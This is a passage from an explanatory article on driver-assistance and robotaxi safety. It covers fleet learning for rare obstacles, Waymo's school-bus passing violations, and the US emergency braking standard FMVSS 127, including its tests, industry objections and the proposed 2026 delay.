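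Models can also learn from takeovers. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes a model trained partly on the moments before a takeover. On the unfamiliar routes in Fail2Drive, its success rate was about 8 percentage points higher than that of SimLingo, one of the models Gerstenecker and colleagues had tested. The new model slowed and stopped for the blocked road, although its training had not included that situation.

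By editing or simulating scenes, engineers can create 1,000 examples of an overturned truck without driving 100 billion miles to find them, but they still have to think of the situation first. Training on more examples of rare scenes also does not guarantee a large improvement. When Xu and colleagues trained a simple model on Waymo's collection of rare scenes, its score rose from 7.14 to 7.22 out of 10. The score measures how closely a planned path matches ones that human raters approved.

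These are all research models, and ReactBench-AD covers only speeds of 5 to 40 km/h (3 to 25 mph). The results show how learned driving can fail, but not how often Tesla's production software fails.

### What Tesla's record shows

Fleet learning probably works best for frequent problems that drivers' reactions clearly reveal. False slowing in Teslas was one such problem, because drivers often pressed the accelerator to override it. Retraining may well have contributed to the steep fall in reports of it by 2026, although NHTSA's figures do not separate the effect of retraining from that of other software changes.

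Progress with rare obstacles is harder to measure. Teslas hit overturned trucks in Taiwan and California after the company introduced free-space detection, and one with a much newer end-to-end network ran over debris in 2025. These crashes show that the gap has not closed completely, but nobody outside Tesla can tell how much it has narrowed without knowing how many similar obstacles its cars avoided.

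Volunteers' reports suggest the software improved overall. Fortune cites data from a crowd-sourced website in which the distance between critical interventions in city driving rose from 21 to 40 miles. Volunteers choose what to report, so the trend is more useful than the exact numbers. Interventions this frequent are also mostly for ordinary mistakes, which could fall sharply even if the software handled overturned trucks no better.

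Tesla's own figures are much more favourable. Its European application reports 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions with Full Self-Driving than in Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust the fleet comparison for weather, lighting or traffic. The figures also measure the driver and the system together, so an obstacle that the network missed but the driver avoided does not count as a collision.

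Tesla also reports that AEB activated 74 to 84 percent less often with Full Self-Driving on. The cars may have gotten into fewer emergencies. But AEB also doesn't activate when the cameras miss an obstacle, so a low count does not rule out misses.

Tesla also reports no collisions caused by the system in 793,000 miles of testing by its engineers in Europe. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate could be as high as one in 264,000 miles. According to Electrek, Tesla says the average American driver has one major collision per 660,000 miles. The European test was therefore too short to show that the system matches an average driver, let alone that it handles a situation that occurs once in 100 million miles.

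### Waymo's robotaxis and school buses

Waymo's robotaxis carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, yet they repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. A school bus is a large, familiar object, so these repeated mistakes suggest that missing sensors are not the only problem.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo robotaxi in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo found a software problem that could let a car drive on after slowing or stopping for the bus, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The cars had evidently detected something that called for caution, so the failure was probably in deciding how long to wait.

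Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said the new version performed better than human drivers in these situations. In December it recalled 3,000 vehicles, according to Education Week (2026). Violations continued in Austin, Texas, where the school district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, including one that week, according to School Transportation News. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025.

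These counts do not disprove Waymo's comparison with human drivers, because they leave out the buses its cars passed correctly. But they do show that one update did not eliminate the problem, even though Waymo had detailed recordings, extra sensors and a clear definition of it. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning makes bad behaviour harder to correct, because engineers cannot easily tell which training data would change it.

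Waymo has also had trouble with fixed objects. It recalled its software in 2024 after a car hit a utility pole, and again in 2025 after several cars hit gates and chains. Lidar directly measures distance, which Tesla's software has to learn to estimate, but Waymo's software still has to determine from that measurement that the car should stop. Waymo therefore still has to choose the right training examples and check that they worked.

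### Data that would settle the question

Total miles and overall collision rates cannot show whether fleet learning closes a particular gap. To show that, manufacturers would have to publish, for each software version, how many stopped vehicles, crossing trailers, motorcycles and pieces of debris their cars encountered, how often the software responded in time, and how many false alarms it produced.

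The software being tested cannot be used to count the hazards that cars encounter, because it would leave out any it missed. Police and highway agencies already record where and when trucks overturn or cars break down. A manufacturer could match those records to cars that passed the scene and examine their video, whether or not a trigger had fired. This would work only if the cars kept the video long enough.

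Testing each new version on a fixed set of recordings that engineers never use for training would show whether it had lost an old ability. Manufacturers could also publish how performance changes as they add 10, 100 or 1,000 training examples of one obstacle. If the miss rate for motorcycles at night fell steadily as examples increased, that would be strong evidence for Karpathy's view, and outside laboratories could check the result on a track.

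Koopman's argument is testable too. A company could sort its cars' failures into kinds by a fixed method and report how many kinds had occurred exactly once. If that number divided by the miles driven falls steeply as the fleet grows, new kinds of failure are running out. If it hardly changes, another 10 billion miles of similar data will do little to prevent new kinds of failure.

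## 2024 to 2026: Emergency braking at highway speed and the US rule

In May 2024 NHTSA adopted a mandatory standard for automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), which covers new cars, SUVs, vans and pickups rated at up to 10,000 pounds. It is much stricter than the voluntary commitment of 2016. A car must avoid hitting a stopped car at up to 50 mph if its driver does nothing, and at up to 62 mph if the driver brakes. Carmakers object that at such speeds a car has to brake before it is clear whether the driver needs help, and the physics partly supports this objection.

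### Braking against steering

Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, but the distance a car needs to steer around an obstacle grows only in proportion to speed, because moving sideways takes the same time however fast the car is going:

steering distance = v · √(2y / s)

Here *v* is the speed, *y* the distance the car has to move sideways and *s* its sideways acceleration. Moving 2 m is enough to clear a stopped car. A violent swerve on a dry road, at 6 m/s², covers that distance in 0.82 seconds. The table compares this swerve with hard braking at 8 m/s².

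| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to move 2 m sideways | Collision speed if the car brakes only when it is too late to steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 mph | 4 m | 7 m | none |
| 31 mph | 12 m | 11 m | under 8 mph |
| 50 mph | 31 m | 18 m | 32 mph |
| 62 mph | 48 m | 23 m | 45 mph |
| 90 mph | 101 m | 33 m | 74 mph |

Below about 29 mph, AEB can still stop in time if it waits until the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle. This is one reason city-speed systems worked well early on. AEB has to start braking 0.9 seconds before that point at 62 mph, and 1.7 seconds before it at 90 mph. During that time, the forward sensors cannot distinguish an attentive driver who is about to change lanes from one who is reading a phone.

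The calculation somewhat exaggerates the conflict. Few drivers swerve at 6 m/s², and the formula leaves out the time needed to straighten the car afterwards. There may also be no free lane to steer into. A car with a driver-facing camera could reduce the conflict by braking earlier when the driver is looking away.

### What the standard requires

*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), is the rule in force in August 2026. In each test, the car must warn the driver and brake without touching the vehicle ahead. NHTSA can choose any speed within the ranges below.

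| Vehicle ahead | Test speed if the driver does not brake | Test speed if the driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 10–80 km/h (6–50 mph) | 70–100 km/h (43–62 mph) |
| Moving at 20 km/h (12 mph) | 40–80 km/h (25–50 mph) | 70–100 km/h (43–62 mph) |
| Braking at 0.3 to 0.5 g from the same speed, 12 to 40 m ahead | 50 or 80 km/h (31 or 50 mph) | 50 or 80 km/h (31 or 50 mph) |

In the tests with driver braking, a robot presses the pedal one second after the warning, and the car has to add force if the robot's braking is too weak. This largely avoids the conflict with steering, because a driver who brakes has shown that the danger is real. It also makes an early warning more important. At 62 mph, a car that does not start braking on its own must warn the driver at least 2.7 seconds before a collision, when it is still 76 m away.

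The 62 mph figure therefore applies to a car whose driver reacts promptly. Drivers in the fatal crashes with Level 2 driver assistance usually did not react at all, and the highest speed tested without a driver reaction is 50 mph. NHTSA may run the tests with cruise control on, so a car has to pass them with ACC engaged. But the rule does not prohibit an ACC like Ford's, which was designed not to respond to stationary vehicles at highway speed.

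AEB must also "operate" at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h (6 and 90 mph), but no test covers speeds above 62 mph. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main US trade group for carmakers, asked NHTSA to define "operate" and to say when a collision is "imminent". NHTSA (2024) declined, and let manufacturers decide when the brakes engage as long as their choice is not "clearly erroneous". The rule's definition of AEB includes systems that only make a crash less severe. A car travelling at 72 mph, the speed of the Ford in Philadelphia, could well satisfy the rule even if it braked only when it was too late to steer and hit a stopped car at about 56 mph.

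Many deaths in rear-end crashes probably involve speeds at which the rule does not require a car to stop by itself. In NHTSA's figures for 2019, 38 percent of fatal rear-end crashes by light vehicles happened on roads with speed limits of 65 mph or more, and about 31 percent happened where the limit was 50 mph or less. Collision speeds may have differed from these limits, and many of the drivers may have braked or hit a moving vehicle.

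### An empty track in daylight

The test track lacks most of the things that made stopped vehicles hard to detect. According to the eCFR, the car may not pass under any bridge, sign or gantry, and nothing except test equipment may be within 7.4 m of either side of its path. The road is dry, straight and nearly level, and the sun is not low in front of the car.

The test has no bridges or guardrails to produce confusing radar echoes, so the stopped car is the only large stationary object ahead. A system could pass by treating every strong stationary echo as an obstacle, but it would then brake for bridges on real roads. A system could also pass if it reliably detects an isolated car but misses one beside a steel barrier.

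NHTSA tests emergency braking for other vehicles only in daylight, although about 44 percent of the fatal rear-end crashes in 2019 happened in the dark. The agency had found that results in darkness were largely consistent with those in daylight, as they were for four of the six cars it compared. The Ford F-150 Lightning did worse in the dark. Approaching a stopped car at 60 km/h (37 mph), it hit the car in three of five daylight runs, at impact speeds of no more than 17 km/h, and in all three runs in the dark, at 23 to 25 km/h.

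### Pedestrians by day and night

Pedestrian tests take place in darkness as well as daylight because 77 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. The car must avoid mannequins that cross the road, stand in it or walk along it. The top test speed is 50 to 65 km/h (31 to 40 mph), depending on the scenario, but AEB for pedestrians must operate up to 73 km/h (45 mph).

The rule requires separate night tests with low and high beams, which can produce different results. In NHTSA's 2023 research, the BMW iX and the F-150 Lightning avoided a mannequin walking along the road at up to 65 km/h with high beams, but only up to 40 km/h with low beams. The Nissan Pathfinder avoided it at up to 50 km/h by day, but not at any tested speed at night. These results are indirect evidence about motorcycles because they show that production cars can respond much later to a narrow target when it is poorly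 lit. A motorcycle's tail lamp should make it easier to detect, but the rule includes no test of this.

### How six cars performed

In the tests behind the final rule, NHTSA drove six models from 2023 and 2024 toward a dummy car. The table shows the daylight runs in which the dummy car was stopped and the driver did not brake. Technicians usually ended a series of runs after repeated or severe collisions.

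| Speed | BMW iX | Ford F-150 Lightning | Hyundai Ioniq 5 | Mazda CX-90 | Nissan Pathfinder | Toyota Corolla Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h (6 mph) | 1 of 5 hit | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 40 km/h (25 mph) | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 50 km/h (31 mph) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 60 km/h (37 mph) | not tested | 3 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 5 |
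| 70 km/h (43 mph) | not tested | not tested | not tested | 3 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 5 |
| 80 km/h (50 mph) | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0 of 5 |

The cars failed in different ways. The Hyundai approached the target at 60 km/h and had slowed to less than 3 km/h when it hit, so it had braked only slightly too late. The BMW hit the target at almost full speed in all four of its collisions, so it had hardly braked. The same model avoided the target in all 30 runs, at up to 80 km/h, when it used its strongest setting for regenerative braking, in which the electric motor slows the car. Thirty successes in a row would be very unlikely if it still had a one-in-five chance of failing, so the setting seems to have mattered. However, the extra deceleration does not obviously explain why the brakes had failed to respond.

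As in the motorcycle tests, a moving vehicle was easier to avoid than a stopped one. The Toyota, BMW and Hyundai avoided a lead car moving at 20 km/h in every run at speeds up to 80 km/h.

In the hardest test, both cars travelled at 80 km/h, 12 m apart, until the one ahead braked at 0.5 g. If the car behind can brake at 8 m/s², it must reach full braking within about 1.4 seconds of the lead car starting to brake to avoid a collision. Only the BMW avoided contact every time. The Toyota hit the target in three of five runs, at 5 km/h or less, and the other four cars also hit it.

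No car passed every test. NHTSA wrote in November 2024 that one tested vehicle "was able to meet the performance requirements", but acknowledged the Toyota's three collisions in the same document. NHTSA's stronger argument is that the Toyota came very close to meeting the standard without being designed for it, and cost less than the average new car.

In other tests, too, automatic braking avoided far fewer collisions at higher speeds. In AAA's 2024 research, the newer cars that had avoided every collision at up to 35 mph avoided about three in four at 45 mph and none at 55 mph. But systems were improving. NHTSA cites IIHS results in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stopped car in every run at 70 km/h rose from 10 percent in the 2023 model year to 56 percent in 2024.

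### Two tests for false alarms

A system that brakes for almost anything could pass all the tests described so far, so FMVSS 127 includes two tests in which the car should not brake hard. In one, it drives over a steel plate, 2.4 by 3.7 m and 25 mm thick, like those used to cover holes during roadworks. In the other, it drives between two parked vehicles.

Automatic braking must not add 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) or more to any braking by the driver. A car that slowed at just under that rate for two seconds would lose about 11 mph and still pass. Many of the Tesla drivers who complained of false braking reported similar losses of speed.

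Both tests address real problems, since a metal plate on the road triggered one of the false alarms in comma.ai's recordings. But neither test includes the railroad crossings and metal overpasses that Nissan named as triggers for its cars. A track test also can't show that false alarms are rare enough for everyday driving. A hundred runs without a false alarm would rule out only rates above about 3 percent per run. A car that passes 150,000 harmless objects a year needs a rate closer to one false alarm per million objects.

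NHTSA acknowledges that the tests are not comprehensive and relies on recalls to deal with other false alarms.

### Carmakers' objections

The Alliance, Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule in 2024. In November the agency clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected one pedestrian test, but it kept the main requirements.

Toyota argued that the rule would cause more false alarms, because AEB would have to intervene earlier to avoid a collision at high speed and no system can predict what the driver ahead intends to do. The Alliance said NHTSA should have tried to quantify the added risk. NHTSA replied that the companies had supplied no data on how many more false alarms to expect. It had no such data either, so its cost-benefit analysis assumed that the false-alarm rate would stay the same.

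That assumption is convenient, because braking earlier with the same detector should cause more false alarms. A better detector could offset the increase, but nobody has shown that it will. NHTSA's claim that the rule would be worthwhile even with more false braking is better supported. It estimates the net benefit at $5.8 billion or more, so the additional false braking would have to do at least that much harm to cancel it. The investigations of false braking found nothing close to that much harm.

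The Alliance also said it would be unfair to require more sensitive systems and then recall cars for false alarms. It compared the false alarms to the injuries from early air bags, which NHTSA had addressed by changing the standard. NHTSA replied that those air bags injured people because they deployed with the force needed to meet the standard at the time, whereas FMVSS 127 does not require a car to brake when the road is empty. The distinction is sound, but a stricter braking standard can still make false alarms harder to avoid, because reducing misses tends to increase false alarms.

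Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow collisions at up to 10 km/h (6 mph). NHTSA calculated that this would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries and one more death a year among pedestrians alone. It had less reliable injury data for collisions between vehicles, but concluded that allowing contact would reduce the rule's benefit in those crashes too.

The exemption would do little to prevent early braking. A car that hits the target at 10 km/h needs only about another half a metre to stop, so at 50 mph it could start braking just 0.02 seconds later than one that stops just in time. But the exemption would make the test much easier to pass. The Hyundai would have passed its stopped-car runs at 60 km/h, and the Toyota would have failed none of the vehicle tests described here.

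The US rule requires a car to avoid contact in every test run. The Alliance pointed out that stopping distance varies with temperature, tyres and road surface, by 2.5 to 3 m in one of its examples. If a car needs 3 m more than is available, it hits the target at about 15 mph. One option petitioners suggested was to pass a car that avoids contact in five runs out of seven.

Under that rule, a car that fails one run in five would still pass about 85 percent of the time, which is too lenient for a system that occasionally fails to recognise the target at all. But if every run must be passed, good systems can also fail. A system that succeeds in 99 percent of runs has about a 39 percent chance of failing at least once in 50. NHTSA said manufacturers could build in a margin. Allowing for a 3 m variation at 50 mph means braking about 0.13 seconds earlier, which is practical. The margin does not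 help when the software fails to recognise the target.

NHTSA estimates that the rule will cost $354 million a year. Most of this is for software, but about $72 million is for radar in the 5 percent of vehicles that need another sensor. The total is roughly $23 per vehicle if Americans buy about 15.5 million light vehicles a year. Carmakers said NHTSA had underestimated the hardware and redesign they would need. The agency had already accepted part of that argument when it added the radar cost and extended the deadline from three or four years to about five.

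NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year, including pedestrian deaths and injuries. To make this estimate, it compared cars that pass the tests with the average performance of the cars it tested. The estimate depends on how well track results carry over to real roads, which is uncertain because of the test conditions.

### Trucks, motorcycles, cut-outs and debris

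FMVSS 127 does not test most of the situations behind the crashes that recur with driver assistance, because it defines a "lead vehicle" as a test device that imitates a passenger car, faces the same way as the car being tested and is ahead of it in the same lane. The general requirement that emergency braking operate at up to 90 mph also refers to a lead vehicle, so it does not clearly fill these gaps.

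**Crossing trucks.** The rule covers only vehicles facing the same way as the car, so a car could meet the standard and still drive under the side of a crossing tractor-trailer without braking, as the Teslas did in Williston and Delray Beach. The rule also does not require a test with the back of a stopped trailer, although AEB prevents a smaller share of crashes into trucks than into cars.

A car that stops for the dummy car in every run can still hit a motorcycle, as production models did in IIHS's tests. FMVSS 127 does not directly require manufacturers to fix this, so the pressure to do so comes from ratings such as IIHS's.

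In the federal test, the car drives straight toward the target, with nothing in between, for at least the last five seconds before a collision would occur. At 50 mph, that is 111 m. In a highway cut-out, the lead vehicle swerves away to reveal a stopped car, and the driver behind may have only three seconds. A system that needs four seconds to confirm that a stopped car is real might pass the federal test but would fail to stop in the cut-out.

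**Debris and overturned trucks.** The 2021 law that ordered the rule requires a warning if a collision is imminent with a vehicle ahead "or an object in the path of travel", so NHTSA includes objects in its definition of AEB. But no test uses a barrier, an overturned truck or a piece of tyre. The only object on the road in the tests is the steel plate, and a car fails if it brakes hard for the plate. NHTSA says it needs more research before it can propose wider performance tests.

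Despite these gaps, the standard could still help prevent such crashes, because a better sensor added to pass the nighttime pedestrian tests may also detect motorcycles earlier. But the rule does not require this, so a buyer cannot assume it of a car just because the car complies.

### European, UN and Chinese standards

Several suppliers, including ZF and Aptiv, urged NHTSA to adopt requirements closer to UN Regulation 152, which the European Union applies to new cars. The regulation requires a car to avoid a stopped car at up to about 40 km/h (25 mph). At 60 km/h (37 mph), the highest speed for which it sets a maximum impact speed, the car may still hit the stopped car at up to 35 km/h (22 mph). The regulation also allows drivers to switch AEB off and permits a small share of failed test runs.

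These limits allow AEB to wait until the driver can no longer steer away. At both 40 and 60 km/h, a car can meet them by braking at 8 m/s² from 0.7 seconds before the collision, slightly later than the 0.82 seconds needed for the swerve. FMVSS 127 requires the same car to start braking 1.4 seconds before a collision at 50 mph. The UN regulation therefore carries less risk of interfering with an attentive driver, but it also allows cars to hit a stopped vehicle at speeds where many current models can avoid it.

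Euro NCAP's ratings are not a condition of sale, but they cover a wider range of hazards than either regulation, including motorcyclists, crossing cars and cut-outs. Cars earn partial credit for slowing down even if they don't avoid the collision.

China introduced a voluntary AEB standard for passenger cars in 2021 and later drafted a mandatory replacement that adds pedestrians and two-wheelers. This reflects how common electric scooters are in China. FMVSS 127 omits two-wheelers, so the Chinese draft covers one of its gaps, but a scooter in a city is a slower and usually closer target than a motorcycle on a dark freeway.

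### The court petition and the proposed delay

In January 2025 the Alliance asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule. That month, President Trump ordered a freeze on pending regulations, and NHTSA (2025) postponed the November amendments until 20 March. In April 2026, Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the litigation and the freeze had left carmakers "in limbo" about when the rule would take effect and in what form.

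On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving manufacturers two more years to comply. The deadline would move from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031 for most manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. The proposal is open to public comment for 60 days after its official publication, although the headline of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests a final decision. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, correctly reports it as a proposal. The 2029 deadline stays in force unless NHTSA adopts the change.

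NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency cites preliminary tests in which cars from the 2025 model year had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement omits the models, test speeds and failure rates, so the results cannot be compared with those of the six cars from 2023 and 2024.

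Even if most of the 2025 cars failed, that would not show that manufacturers cannot meet the 2029 deadline, which was still four years away. When carmakers made the same argument in 2024, NHTSA replied that it could set standards that force companies to improve their technology, and that existing cars did not yet have to comply. The better argument for a delay is that carmakers go several years between redesigns of a model, and new sensors are hard to add in between. If the 2025 cars are far from passing, some models may not be redesigned in time.

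Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety groups and insurers, called the delay unnecessary. In her *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, she says that the industry already had more than five years to comply and that about 90 percent of new cars have some form of AEB. The 90 percent figure is weak support for her argument, because a car can have AEB and still fail at 37 mph, as several did in NHTSA's tests. Chase also finds it hard to reconcile the delay with the government's efforts to deploy autonomous vehicles faster, since they also depend on automatic braking.

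NHTSA estimates that the rule would save 362 lives over the lifetime of each year's new vehicles. By that rough measure, a two-year delay would mean up to about 720 additional deaths, spread over decades. The real number would be lower, because NHTSA expects many models to comply early.

The proposal may also lead to changes in the requirements. It would clarify the permitted variation in test speed and add a procedure to check whether a car detects faults in its own AEB, which NHTSA refused to do in 2024. The agency is asking for data on practicability, false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking. Chase opposes any weakening of the standard. If carmakers respond with false-alarm rates measured on the road, NHTSA could for the first time test its assumption that stricter braking requirements will not increase false alarms.
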